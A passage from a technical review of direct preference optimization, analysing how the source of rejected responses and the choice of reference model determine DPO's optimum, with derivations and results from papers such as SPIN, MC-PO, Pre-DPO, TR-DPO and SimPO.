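Song and colleagues' remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the existing pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on responses sampled from the policy during training. These responses don't need labels because the penalty depends only on their probabilities under the policy and the reference model. In their experiments, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO on summarization, stayed closer to the reference model in KL divergence, and did better on general chat benchmarks. These results support the view that DPO's weak control over unseen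 responses matters in practice, although fresh samples could help for other reasons.

Their negative result is a worst-case one, showing that some policies with a low DPO loss are bad, but not that training will find one of them. Which policy training finds depends on how the network generalizes. Song and colleagues argue that this can help the developer. If the best responses are missing from the data, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses should fall, and a network that generalizes well will move the freed probability to the better responses. Generalization can also do harm, as in Razin and colleagues' experiment, where training a model on refusals made it refuse less.

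Song and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote the data, so a response that is common under the reference model is also common in the dataset. With sourced pairs, a response can be common under the reference model but rare or absent in the dataset. A policy may therefore stay close to its reference model and still give responses that neither source of the pairs ever produces, so its closeness to the reference model is no evidence that the data cover its responses. The rejected responses are the part of the dataset that a developer can most easily change to improve coverage.

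## Choosing rejected responses so that training reaches a given target

For sourced pairs, DPO's optimum depends on the reference model, the chosen distribution and the rejected distribution. A developer who wants a particular policy can therefore fix the reference model and the chosen distribution, then solve for the rejected distribution.

### Solving for the rejected distribution

Write π* for the target policy. Setting DPO's optimum for sourced pairs equal to π* and rearranging gives

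π_l(y|x) ∝ π_w(y|x) · [π_ref(y|x)/π*(y|x)]^β

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, derived the case in which the chosen responses come from the reference model. This is roughly the situation after a developer fine-tunes the reference on the chosen responses. Then π_w = π_ref, and

π_l(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π_ref(y|x)/π*(y|x)]^β

They prove that under this condition no other rejected distribution leads DPO to π*. As before, the two responses in a pair must be drawn independently, and the data must cover every response.

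On a logarithmic scale, the rejected distribution lies on the opposite side of the reference from the target, at β times the target's distance from the reference. If the target produces a response less often than the reference does, the rejected source should therefore produce it more often. When β is small, the rejected source should differ only slightly from the reference.

Suppose the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the target is 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. At β = 1, the rejected source should give them 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. At β = 0.1, it should give them 0.576, 0.318 and 0.106, which is almost the same as the reference. At this β, the optimal policy is also very sensitive to small changes in the rejected source. If the source instead gave them 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, the resulting policy would give A 92% instead of 80%.

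Won and colleagues offer the formula to settle a disagreement among practitioners about whether the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses should be large or small. At the values of β that people use, the formula implies that the gap should be very small. This result applies to training that runs to the optimum, so it is weak evidence against large gaps in runs that stop early.

The general formula also shows how to make the policy copy the chosen distribution. Setting π* = π_w gives

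π_l(y|x) ∝ π_w(y|x)^(1−β) · π_ref(y|x)^β

At β = 1, the required distribution of rejected responses is the reference model, as in NCE. At β = 0.1, it is nine tenths of the way from the reference model to the chosen distribution on a logarithmic scale.

For any other target, the developer needs to know π*, the policy training is supposed to produce. Won and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest approximating π*, for example by iterative refinement with strong teacher models. But a developer who has a good enough teacher can fine-tune on its answers instead. The formula is probably more useful for working out which target a proposed source of rejected responses implies.

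### Tests on synthetic and real preferences

Won and colleagues tested the formula on a toy policy that picks one of 32 options. They drew the reference's logits (unnormalized log-probabilities) at random and divided them by a temperature to get the target's, making the target sharper or flatter than the reference. With β = 1, the rejected distribution is the target's mirror image around the reference, with logits equal to twice the reference's minus the target's. They drew chosen options from the reference and rejected ones from this mirrored distribution.

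Won and colleagues measured distance from the target by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. DPO brought this close to zero and, at every temperature they tried, ended nearer the target than four other preference losses (SLiC, ORPO, SimPO and Cal-DPO). The comparison was favorable to the other four, because they tuned each one and selected its settings by the lowest divergence it reached at any point in training. But they had built the data so that DPO's optimum would be the target, and the other losses have different optima. The experiment confirms the algebra, but it used 32 options and unlimited samples, a much simpler setting than text.

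Won and colleagues also ran a test on real data. They trained Mistral-7B on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro, once with DPO's usual score β log(π/π_ref) and once with β log π, which leaves out the reference. A separate reward model rated the policies trained with the usual score higher. Won and colleagues conclude that these datasets encode the ratio between the target and the reference, rather than the target. The result favours keeping a reference in the loss, but it is not evidence for the formula, because the rejected responses didn't come from the distribution that the formula prescribes.

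The same paper proposes an explanation for likelihood displacement, the fall in the probability of chosen responses during DPO. Won and colleagues normalize the ratio π*/π_ref to sum to one and compare its entropy, a measure of spread, with that of the reference. They argue that when the normalized ratio has higher entropy, training flattens the policy, and responses near the reference's peaks lose probability. On UltraFeedback, they estimated the ratio's entropy at 464 to 696 nats, depending on β, compared with 375 for the reference, and the chosen responses did lose probability. They describe the argument as qualitative, and they treat one later entropy estimate as an outlier because it was so unstable.

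Their assumption about the data implies displacement without relying on entropy. If the chosen responses are sampled from the reference, their average log-probability is lower under the target than under the reference by exactly KL(π_ref ‖ π*). Reaching any target other than the reference therefore lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

Preventing that loss had mixed effects. Won and colleagues built DPO-PG, a variant of DPO that makes the chosen responses more likely and removes any part of the update that would also raise the rejected ones. With Gemma-2-9B trained on Magpie-Pro, DPO-PG won 24.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, while DPO won 33.8% to 36.7%, depending on β. But DPO-PG ranked higher than DPO on eight question-answering benchmarks.

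### Hard negatives from the current model

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, avoid the unknown target by using the current policy to select rejected responses. They start from maximum likelihood and treat each chosen response as an observation from the model

p(y|x) ∝ μ(y|x) · [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]^β

where μ is the source of the candidate responses. To make the observation more likely, training has to raise its score and lower the average score of responses drawn from p. Sampling from p exactly is impractical because of its normalizer. Contrastive divergence, which Hinton introduced in 2002, approximates the average with a short random walk that starts from the observed data. Their algorithm, MC-PO, takes a single step:

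1. Collect the chosen response and a set of candidates from μ.
2. Give each one the weight [π/π_ref]^β under the current policy, and scale the weights to sum to one.
3. Draw a response with these probabilities and use it as the rejected one in the DPO loss.

The candidates come from a fixed dataset, and only their sampling weights change during training. At the start the policy equals the reference, so the weights are equal and MC-PO picks uniformly at random. Later it favours "hard negatives", the candidates that have gained the most probability relative to the reference. The preference is mild at β = 0.1, where a candidate whose probability ratio is 22,000 times another's gets only 2.7 times the weight.

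The optimum for this scheme follows from the formula for sourced pairs, although Chen, Liu and colleagues do not derive it. With many candidates, the rejected distribution approaches p, and substituting p for π_l gives a policy proportional to π_ref · (π_w/μ)^(1/(2β)). Ordinary DPO with rejected responses from μ would reach the same policy if β were doubled. Hard negatives therefore reduce the overshoot but do not change its direction.

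Two of the three models were trained on data from Nectar, which has seven ranked responses per prompt from various language models. The top-ranked response was the chosen one, and the five lowest-ranked were candidates for the rejected response. The third model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, generated its own responses, and a larger model picked the best. An online version, OnMC-PO, periodically regenerates the responses with the current policy during training. The table gives win rates in percent against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, averaged over three random seeds.

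| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random rejected response | 25.1 / 42.0 | 33.7 / 60.3 | 64.2 / 75.9 |
| MC-PO | 30.9 / 52.8 | 35.8 / 63.8 | 66.9 / 76.7 |
| OnMC-PO | 30.5 / 52.9 | 39.7 / 64.2 | 72.6 / 77.7 |

The largest gains are the least certain, because DPO's scores with Mistral had standard deviations of 6.8 and 11.9 points across seeds. Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute the small gains on the Instruct model to the similarity of its candidates. Much of the online improvement probably comes from fresh responses rather than from how OnMC-PO selects them. Online DPO with randomly selected rejected responses also reached 72.6 on AlpacaEval 2, though only 73.3 on Arena-Hard.

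Other comparisons give clearer support for hard negatives. Always choosing the candidate with the lowest weight led to worse and more variable scores. Pairing the chosen response with every candidate quadrupled the training time and still gave lower scores than MC-PO, which takes about 30% longer than DPO.

A rejected response can closely resemble the chosen one and still be of little use for training. Chen, Liu and colleagues made rejected responses by swapping two tokens in the chosen response. Llama 3.1 8B trained only on these pairs won 1.1% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons. When they instead added the swapped-token responses to a set of candidates, selecting the rejected response at random gave a win rate of 23.6%, and MC-PO gave 29.0%.

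### Rejected responses from the current policy

A more direct approach is to draw every rejected response from the current policy while the chosen responses and the reference stay fixed. The rejected distribution then changes as the policy learns. Training settles only at a policy that is already optimal for rejected responses drawn from itself:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π_w(y|x)/π(y|x)]^(1/β)

Collecting the powers of π on the left gives

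π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/(1+β)) · π_w(y|x)^(1/(1+β))

This is a weighted geometric average of the reference and the chosen distribution π_w. At β = 1 the two have equal weight. At β = 0.1, π_w has ten elevenths of the weight, and as β approaches zero the policy approaches π_w. If the reference is uniform and π_w gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the policy at β = 0.1 gives them 0.58, 0.31 and 0.11.

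With fixed rejected responses, a small β instead produces a large overshoot. In the earlier example of a fluent fabrication, fixed rejected responses from the weaker model led to a policy that wrote the fabrication almost 99% of the time at β = 0.1. With the same reference but rejected responses from the current policy, the policy would write it about once in 1,200 answers, close to the stronger model's once in 1,000. When the policy begins to overproduce a response, that response appears more often among the rejected ones, so training lowers its probability again.

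Pan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the gradient. When the DPO scores are small, every pair has a weight of about one half. The rejected responses then contribute the average of the gradient of log π over the policy's own samples. This average is always zero, because probabilities sum to one and raising some must lower others. Only the push toward the chosen responses remains, and it is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning. The next term in the expansion adds a KL penalty, so training approximately minimizes

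−E log π(y_w|x) + (β/2) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The penalty understates the pull toward the reference because Pan and colleagues' approximation drops other terms that are just as large. Near the end of training, these terms double the penalty's effect. When β is small, the policy still stays close to π_w with or without the dropped terms.

A developer who wants π_w could fine-tune on the chosen responses without generating rejected ones. Pan and colleagues ran both procedures and got similar scores.

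How often the developer refreshes the rejected responses also matters. Suppose training runs to the optimum on one batch of rejected responses before the policy writes the next. Each round then multiplies the policy's error, which is its difference in log-probability from the settling point, by −1/β. At β = 0.1, the error changes sign and grows tenfold every round. Frequent refreshing avoids this because the policy moves only a little between batches.

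### Self-play with a moving reference

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which also replaces the reference. It starts with a model already fine-tuned on a set of good answers. In each round, the current model writes its own answers to the same prompts, and training with the DPO loss teaches a copy of it to prefer the good answers over the model's own. The current model is the reference for that round, and the trained copy takes its place in the next. The rejected responses therefore come from the reference, which is the distribution in the denominator, so the mismatch factor is 1 by construction.

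If training reaches the minimum of the loss in round t, the new policy is

π_(t+1)(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · [π_w(y|x)/π_t(y|x)]^(1/β)

Let the log error be log π_t − log π_w. Taking logarithms of the update and subtracting log π_w from both sides shows that each round multiplies the log error by (1 − 1/β) and adds a constant that is the same for every response.

| β | Factor per round | Effect on the log error |
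|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | Halves each round |
| 1 | 0 | Vanishes after one round |
| 0.6 | −0.67 | Changes sign but shrinks |
| 0.5 | −1 | Changes sign and never shrinks |
| 0.1 | −9 | Changes sign and grows ninefold |

Training therefore converges only if β is above one half. For example, suppose A should be twice as likely as B, but the model currently writes them equally often. At β = 0.1, one exact round makes A 1,024 times as likely as B, and the next makes B 2^80 times as likely as A.

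Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that π_w is a stopping point of their procedure for every β, and that at any other policy some β gives a further update. They also write that the process "naturally converges" to π_w, but this does not follow for a small β. To keep training stable, they recommend raising β as the policy nears the target, and the factors in the table support that advice.

Partial training makes a small β workable. Suppose each round moves the policy only a fraction f of the way to that round's optimum, measured in log-probability. Each round then multiplies the error by 1 − f/β. At β = 0.1, the error shrinks for any f below 0.2 and disappears at f = 0.1. Real training does not move every response by the same fraction, but the calculation shows why a short round can bring the policy closer to π_w even when a complete round would far overshoot it.

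Chen, Deng and colleagues applied SPIN to a version of Mistral-7B already fine-tuned on UltraChat, a set of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models, using 50,000 prompts from that data. Over four rounds, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2, with gains of 2.7 points in the first round, 1.3 in the second, and about 1.0 in the last two together. Further fine-tuning on the same answers instead added less than one point. After the first round, the SPIN model roughly matched a DPO model trained from the same starting point on about 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had judged.

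From the second round on in these runs, the current model served as the reference, but half of the rejected responses were left over from the previous round, when an older model wrote them. Reusing these responses made the data change more gradually, which may have slowed any oscillation, but the experiments do not isolate this effect.

If SPIN's target is the distribution of the fine-tuning answers, then fine-tuning has the same target, and SPIN's improvement over it needs explaining. A small β may make the policy overshoot the target in a useful direction. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, suggest another explanation, from work on image generation. Maximum likelihood severely penalizes a model for giving a real example almost no probability, so a model too small to fit the data exactly spreads its probability too widely and produces some poor samples.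 A loss that uses the model's own samples as negatives directly lowers the probability of those poor samples.

Their method, DDO, trains an image generator to distinguish real images from images generated by a frozen copy of itself. The classifier's log-odds are the log-ratio of the trained model to the frozen one. The loss is pointwise, so it needs no pairs, and it is minimized when the model matches the data distribution. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) presents the same objective in work on language models that generate many tokens in parallel.

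In practice, Zheng and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by a β between 0.01 and 0.1, because the log-likelihoods of images can reach the thousands and would otherwise saturate the logistic function. They also adjust the relative weight of real and generated images. With a suitable weight, one round has the same optimum as SPIN, and they note that this optimum can "overshoot" the data when β is below 1. They therefore stop each round early and use the best model as the reference for the next.

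Each round takes less than 1% of the original training. On 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet pictures, the Fréchet inception distance fell from 1.60 to 0.97. This distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The best results took dozens of rounds, though three rounds lowered the distance to 1.31. In a comparison on a smaller image dataset, more maximum-likelihood training did not help. Zheng and colleagues selected models by the same distance they report, which probably makes the final figures look slightly better than they should.

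### Which pairs to send to a judge

When a judge labels the pairs and its choices approximately follow the Bradley-Terry model, the source of the responses hardly changes the optimum and mainly affects how many comparisons the developer needs.

Comparisons between responses of similar quality provide the most information about the reward gap. If one response beats the other with probability p, a single comparison provides p(1 − p) units of statistical information about the gap. This is 0.25 for equally good responses, 0.045 for a gap of 3 and 0.0066 for a gap of 5. Measuring a gap of 5 to a given precision therefore takes almost 40 times as many comparisons as measuring a gap near zero.

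Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, studied how the source of responses affects training speed when the gradient is exact. With uniformly sampled responses, DPO's error shrinks by a constant factor per step. They proved that convergence is quadratic with a sampler that adapts to the current policy, meaning the number of correct digits roughly doubles each step. Their practical version of this sampler mixes the logits of the policy and the reference.

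*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) also uses both models to generate responses for labelling. It chooses the sampling distribution so that the gradient of the preference loss aligns with the gradient of the true reward objective. Both results assume a Bradley-Terry judge. If that assumption fails, the choice of sampler can also change the optimum.

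## Experiments that change, update or remove the reference model

If the preference pairs and the starting policy stay the same, a change of reference model changes only one number per pair. This number is the reference margin, log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x), which is negative when the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability. The policy margin is the same quantity for the policy. DPO's loss depends only on β times the difference between the two margins, and so does the weight that a pair gets in each training step:

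weight = σ( β · (reference margin − policy margin) )

A new reference may improve the results for several reasons. It may be closer to the source of the rejected responses, which brings the mismatch factor closer to 1. It may be a better distribution to start from or to tilt, or it may move weight onto more useful pairs. The last two are hard to tell apart, because the reference margin sets both the weight of a pair and the point at which that weight fades.

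β affects which of these is plausible. At β = 10, a pair has a weight of 0.99995 if the policy margin is 1 nat below the reference margin and 0.00005 if it is 1 nat above. Training therefore raises each policy margin to the reference margin and stops there. At β = 0.01, even a difference of 10 nats gives weights of only 0.525 and 0.475, so early in training all pairs count about equally.

### A stronger model as the reference

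Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, kept the starting policy but replaced the usual reference with stronger models. They used UltraFeedback to train a fine-tuned Mistral 7B and the 7B version of Tulu 2, which derives from Llama 2. The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2, at the best β for each combination.

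| Reference model | Reference's own score | Mistral policy | Tulu 2 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's starting model | 7.57 (Mistral), 8.50 (Tulu 2) | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 | 11.17 |

The Mistral reference raised the Mistral policy's score by 4 points but left Tulu 2 worse than before training. Llama 3 70B, by far the strongest model, helped Tulu 2 slightly and Mistral not at all. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to be compatible with the policy, perhaps through a shared architecture or similar pretraining data. The results fit this explanation, but two policies and two new references are too few to test it well. The benchmark has about 800 prompts, so sampling error is around one point and Tulu 2's gain of 0.7 may be noise.

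Mistral's gain looks like distillation, where one model learns to imitate a stronger one. The best β rose from 0.01 to 1 with the new reference. At β = 10, where the loss does little except raise policy margins to the reference's, the policy still scored 18.74. The policy came close to the reference's own score but never passed it. A better match to the rejected responses is an unlikely explanation, since UltraFeedback's responses come from a pool of other models, and nobody measured how close either reference was to that pool. The gain also had little practical value, because the reference was the same size and already scored slightly higher.

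### A reference trained on the same preferences

Liu and colleagues also tried a reference that requires no outside model. They used their best DPO-trained Mistral model, which scored 16.24, as the reference for a second run from the original starting point. The new policy scored 16.75.

In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) developed this procedure into a method and tested it on four newer models. They first train a model with DPO or SimPO. They then use DPO to train the original starting model again on the same pairs, with the first trained model as the "guiding" reference. Each cell gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score followed by the Arena-Hard score.

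| Training | Llama 3.2 3B base | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 7B base | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10.5 / 10.6 | 36.3 / 30.6 | 24.8 / 33.1 | 52.2 / 62.9 |
| DPO guided by the DPO model | 12.5 / 11.9 | 39.3 / 34.7 | 27.4 / 32.6 | 53.3 / 68.8 |
| SimPO | 13.1 / 11.7 | 33.8 / 28.1 | 34.7 / 38.1 | 51.7 / 62.4 |
| DPO guided by the SimPO model | 18.1 / 14.0 | 35.0 / 30.0 | 37.2 / 41.6 | 54.6 / 64.5 |

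The second run improved 15 of the 16 scores. Extra training doesn't explain the gain, because two passes of ordinary DPO involve as much training and gave the two Llama models AlpacaEval 2 scores of only 11.0 and 35.2, against 12.5 and 39.3 with the guide. Plain distillation doesn't explain it well either, because the new policy usually outperforms its reference model.

Using the first run's policy as the reference for a second run hardly changes the optimum. If both runs reach their optimum on labelled pairs, with settings β_1 and β_2, the first gives a policy proportional to π_start · exp(r/β_1) and the second gives one proportional to π_start · exp(r/β_1 + r/β_2). A single run with 1/β = 1/β_1 + 1/β_2 would reach the same policy. For the Llama base model, the best settings were 0.005 and then 0.05, equivalent to one run at about 0.0045. So small a change in β seems unlikely to matter,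 so the benefit probably comes from the path training takes.

Pan, Shen and colleagues attribute this result to reweighting: the guide gives more weight to pairs that the policy can learn and less to pairs that conflict with the rest. Their evidence is that weights at the end of training are higher than with ordinary DPO. But the guide has already been trained on these pairs, so it has larger margins on them, and a larger reference margin automatically raises the weight. The higher average therefore doesn't show whether the pairs that gained weight were the ones the policy can learn.

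Their split-data test is more informative. They divided UltraFeedback at random into halves A and B, trained a guide on each half with DPO, and used each guide on both halves. The policy was a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B.

| Pairs used for training | Ordinary DPO | Guide trained on A | Guide trained on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A | 11.6 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Half B | 13.9 | 13.8 | 14.1 |

In both halves, the guide that had trained on the same pairs did better, as the reweighting account predicts. But on half B it gained only 0.2 points over ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO also scored 2.3 points higher on one random half than on the other, a difference as large as the best gain from a guide. The test is therefore only weak evidence for reweighting.

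The Instruct results show that a reference that almost perfectly matches the source of the data need not be the best one. For those models, the starting model generated six responses to each prompt, and a reward model selected the best and the worst. The usual reference was therefore the source of the data, apart from small changes to the sampling settings. Replacing it with a guide moved the reference away from the source, and the scores rose. However, these are labelled pairs, for which the theory gives no reason to match the reference to the source.

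### Several references at once

Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, put several models into the denominator together. Their combined reference is a weighted harmonic mean:

π_combined(y|x) = 1 / Σ_k [α_k / π_k(y|x)]

The weights α_k sum to one. A response has a reasonable probability under the combination only if it has one under every model. With equal weights, probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001 combine to about 0.002.

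They derive this as an approximation to reinforcement learning with one KL penalty per reference because they say the exact solution is hard to obtain, but the exact solution is short. The weighted sum of the penalties is the average of log π − Σ_k α_k log π_k, so the optimum has the weighted geometric mean of the references in place of a single reference. In the example, that mean would be 0.01.

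Models from different families can assign the same text log-probabilities that differ by hundreds of nats, which makes training unstable. Le and colleagues therefore clip the second model's log-probability to within a few percent of the first's. At their usual setting, if the first model assigns a response a log-probability of −300, they clip the second model's to between roughly −315 and −285.

The clipping had a large effect. On the hardest of three small datasets, a Llama 2 policy trained with ordinary DPO ranked 54% of held-out pairs correctly. Adding Mistral as a second reference lowered this to 45% without clipping and raised it to 61% with clipping. A second reference from the Llama family lowered accuracy less without clipping, to 51%, but raised it only to 56% with clipping. Large offsets may also explain why Tulu 2 did badly with a Mistral reference. At β = 1, a pair whose policy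 margin is 100 nats below the reference margin keeps almost its full weight until the policy has closed nearly all of that gap.

These accuracies use the implicit reward, which includes the reference, so a new reference can change the accuracy even if the policy stays the same. Benchmark scores are calculated without the reference, and they improved less. With three references, the average over six benchmarks was 1.0 to 1.3 points higher than with DPO. On larger preference datasets, adding Mistral as a reference raised Llama's accuracy by 3 to 5 points, while adding Llama raised the accuracy of Mistral, the stronger model, by about one point or less. This difference again suggests distillation. The study did not measure whether either model resembled the source of the rejected responses.

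### References that rarely produce the desired answer

A weak reference can hold a policy back in a different way. In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) study models that seldom produce the behaviour the developer wants. Distilling into a small model tends to lose rare behaviours, yet many developers distil first and then run preference training on the small model. Cha and Cho compare this with the reverse order.

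Their first experiment uses mixtures of Gaussians. The true distribution has eight clusters, a broad model has six, and a distilled model has three or four. Training then rewards samples near one chosen cluster. Over 20 random seeds, preference-training the broad model and then distilling it generally gave a higher reward and more samples near the target cluster than distilling first. This held for DPO and two reinforcement learning methods.

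They repeated the comparison with small language models, distilling a SmolLM2 model with 360 million parameters into one with 135 million. A third model acted as a noise-free judge, and the only prompt was the word "The". Preference training before distillation again gave higher rewards, although with DPO, distilling first covered slightly more of the original distribution.

Distilling first also changes the starting policy and the responses it samples for training, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the reference. The better starting distribution explains most of the result without considering the denominator, because the training pairs can include good responses only if the policy produces them. In the Gaussian experiment, the broad model produced more than twice as many samples in the highest-reward region as the three-cluster model before training began.

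Cha and Cho add that DPO's gradient vanishes when the reference gives the chosen response a tiny probability. This is true only later in training, since every pair's gradient starts with a weight of one half. How serious the problem is depends mostly on β. Suppose the reference makes the chosen response a million times less likely than the rejected one. By the time the policy makes them equally likely, the weight is 0.20 at β = 0.1 and 0.00006 at β = 0.7, the value Cha and Cho use in their language-model runs.

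### Updating the reference during training

Another group of methods starts with the usual reference and updates it during training. In 2024, Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed trust-region DPO (TR-DPO), and Kim and colleagues proposed stepwise DPO (sDPO). *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) describes both. TR-DPO either gradually blends the current policy into the reference or periodically replaces the reference with the policy. sDPO trains on parts of the dataset in sequence, using the policy from each part as the reference for the next.

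When the labelled pairs stay fixed, each update of the reference lets the policy move further from the starting model. If K runs all reach their optimum and each uses the previous policy as its reference, the last policy is proportional to π_start · exp(K·r/β), the same as one run with β divided by K. For two responses that start out equally likely, with a judge who prefers A by 9 to 1 and β = 1, the odds of A are 9 after one run, 81 after two and 729 after three. sDPO has the same optimum if its parts are random samples of one dataset. If the reference keeps following the policy, training has no fixed point, because every pair's weight in the gradient returns to one half whenever the reference matches the policy.

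This may be enough to explain TR-DPO's advantage. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that TR-DPO scored 31.8 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with a Llama 3 8B base model, against 24.3 for DPO. The gain was 5.8 points for the Instruct version of that model, and 2.3 and 1.4 points for the base and Instruct versions of Mistral 7B. They tried only β = 0.01 and 0.1 for both methods. TR-DPO could therefore reach policies that DPO, with its fixed reference, would have needed a lower β to reach, and the comparison does not show whether DPO would have done as well at that β. A better match between the reference and the rejected responses is an unlikely explanation, since each update moves the reference towards a policy that training has been steering away from those responses.

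Updating the reference too often also causes problems. Fu and Xue ran three rounds of DPO with Llama 3.2 3B, generating new responses in each round and randomly swapping 10% of the labels. When they used the previous policy as the reference, performance peaked in round two and fell in round three. When they instead averaged the parameters of all the earlier policies, using learned weights, and made the merged model the reference, the final policy won 68.4% of comparisons with the starting model. It won 63.0% when the learned weights collapsed onto a single earlier policy, and 64.8% when they were nearly equal. Averaging probably dilutes errors from the noisy labels. Because the responses change every round, these results reflect new data as well as a new reference.

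### Dropping the reference

Removing the reference model from the DPO loss is equivalent to using a uniform one. If π_ref gives every response the same probability, every reference margin is zero and the score of a response becomes β log π(y|x). Liu and colleagues prove that the corresponding reinforcement learning problem maximizes the average reward plus β times the policy's entropy, which is equivalent to penalizing KL divergence from the uniform distribution. For labelled pairs, the optimum is proportional to exp(r/β). For sourced pairs, setting π_ref to a constant in the earlier formula gives (π_w/π_l)^(1/β).

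A literal uniform distribution would be a very poor reference model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 32,000 times as many responses are possible at 201 tokens as at 200, so nearly all the probability lies on gibberish of the maximum length. A good starting model and a short training run offer some protection against this, and the published methods of this kind add further terms.

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which Xu and colleagues designed for machine translation, adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses. ORPO, by Hong and colleagues, adds a penalty based on the odds of the two responses to that same fine-tuning loss. In both, the chosen distribution takes over as the anchor. SimPO, by Meng and colleagues, has no such term. It divides each log-probability by the response's length in tokens, |y|, and asks the chosen response to win by a fixed amount γ:

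L_SimPO = −E log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

Without the division by length, a long response would score low simply because it contains more tokens. For two responses of 300 tokens, SimPO at β = 2.5 is the same as DPO with a uniform reference and β = 0.008, apart from γ. This equivalence doesn't hold when the lengths differ. The γ term increases the optimal difference in score. If a judge prefers one response by 3 to 1, the optimal difference is log 3, or 1.10, without γ and 1.96 with γ = 1.2.

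When Liu and colleagues removed the reference from DPO without replacing it, the Mistral policy scored 12.84 on AlpacaEval 2, against 16.25 with the reference. The best β without the reference was 100, and the answers were about twice as long as DPO's, as one might expect from a pull towards maximum entropy. They also tried using the starting model's probability of the response without its prompt as the reference, which gave 13.63. ORPO scored 14.7 in a similar setting, and DPO beat it at β = 0.01 but not at 0.1, the customary value at the time.

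The source of the responses affects how much the reference matters. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, trained three Instruct models on UltraFeedback's original responses and again on responses each model wrote. Their method, D2PO, multiplies the contribution of the token at position t by 0.98^t, so even a very long response counts for no more than about 50 tokens. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores.

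| Data and method | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 40.1 | 47.2 | 47.7 |
| Other models' responses: DPO | 40.3 | 48.8 | 49.3 |
| Other models' responses: SimPO | 0.8 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Other models' responses: ORPO | 15.3 | 21.6 | 17.0 |
| Own responses: DPO | 47.6 | 53.4 | 53.3 |
| Own responses: SimPO | 50.3 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| Own responses: ORPO | 39.3 | 51.1 | 47.5 |
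| Own responses: D2PO with reference | 53.5 | 59.7 | 62.1 |
| Own responses: D2PO without reference | 53.9 | 60.8 | 62.4 |

On a model's own responses, D2PO performed as well without the reference as with it. Shao and colleagues found that reference margins on such pairs are closer to zero and vary less than on UltraFeedback's original pairs. A reference whose margins are all near zero is close to a uniform reference, so removing it changes little. On other models' responses, SimPO severely degraded Llama 3 but beat DPO on the other two models, while ORPO did badly on all three.

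SimPO's good results cast doubt on whether matching the reference to the rejected responses is important in practice. SimPO's implicit reference is a uniform distribution, which gives a 300-token response a log-probability of about −3,100, far below what any language model gives its own answers. It would be hard to find a reference further from the rejected responses. Yet in Pan, Shen and colleagues' experiments with the Qwen 2.5 7B base model, SimPO scored 34.7 and DPO 24.8. Either the match matters little in training runs of the usual length, or SimPO's other terms more than make up for the mismatch.

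Length normalization may be the more important of those terms. SimPO's lead over DPO disappeared in the Instruct experiments, where the two responses in a pair were closer in length. The difference averaged 46% of the longer response's length in the original UltraFeedback pairs and 22% to 30% in the regenerated ones.

MaPO, a 2024 method for image generation, also removes the reference model. Yuan and colleagues cite it as another response to reference mismatch.

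### Clipping the reference margin

Yuan and colleagues' Hybrid-DPO (HyPO) drops the reference for pairs with a negative reference margin, meaning that the reference favours the rejected response, and keeps it for the others. Song and colleagues use the same abbreviation for an unrelated method.

With β = 1, a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1, the policy still makes the rejected response 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one. But its margin is already 2 nats higher than the reference's, so the pair's weight has dropped to σ(−2), about 0.12. This has been called premature satisfaction. Better references reduce the number of such pairs but don't eliminate them. On UltraFeedback, about 45% of the pairs had a negative margin even under a Llama 3 8B model already trained on preferences with SimPO.

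Their fix changes one line of code. It replaces the reference margin with max(0, reference margin), so a negative margin counts as zero. In the example, the weight becomes σ(1), or 0.73.

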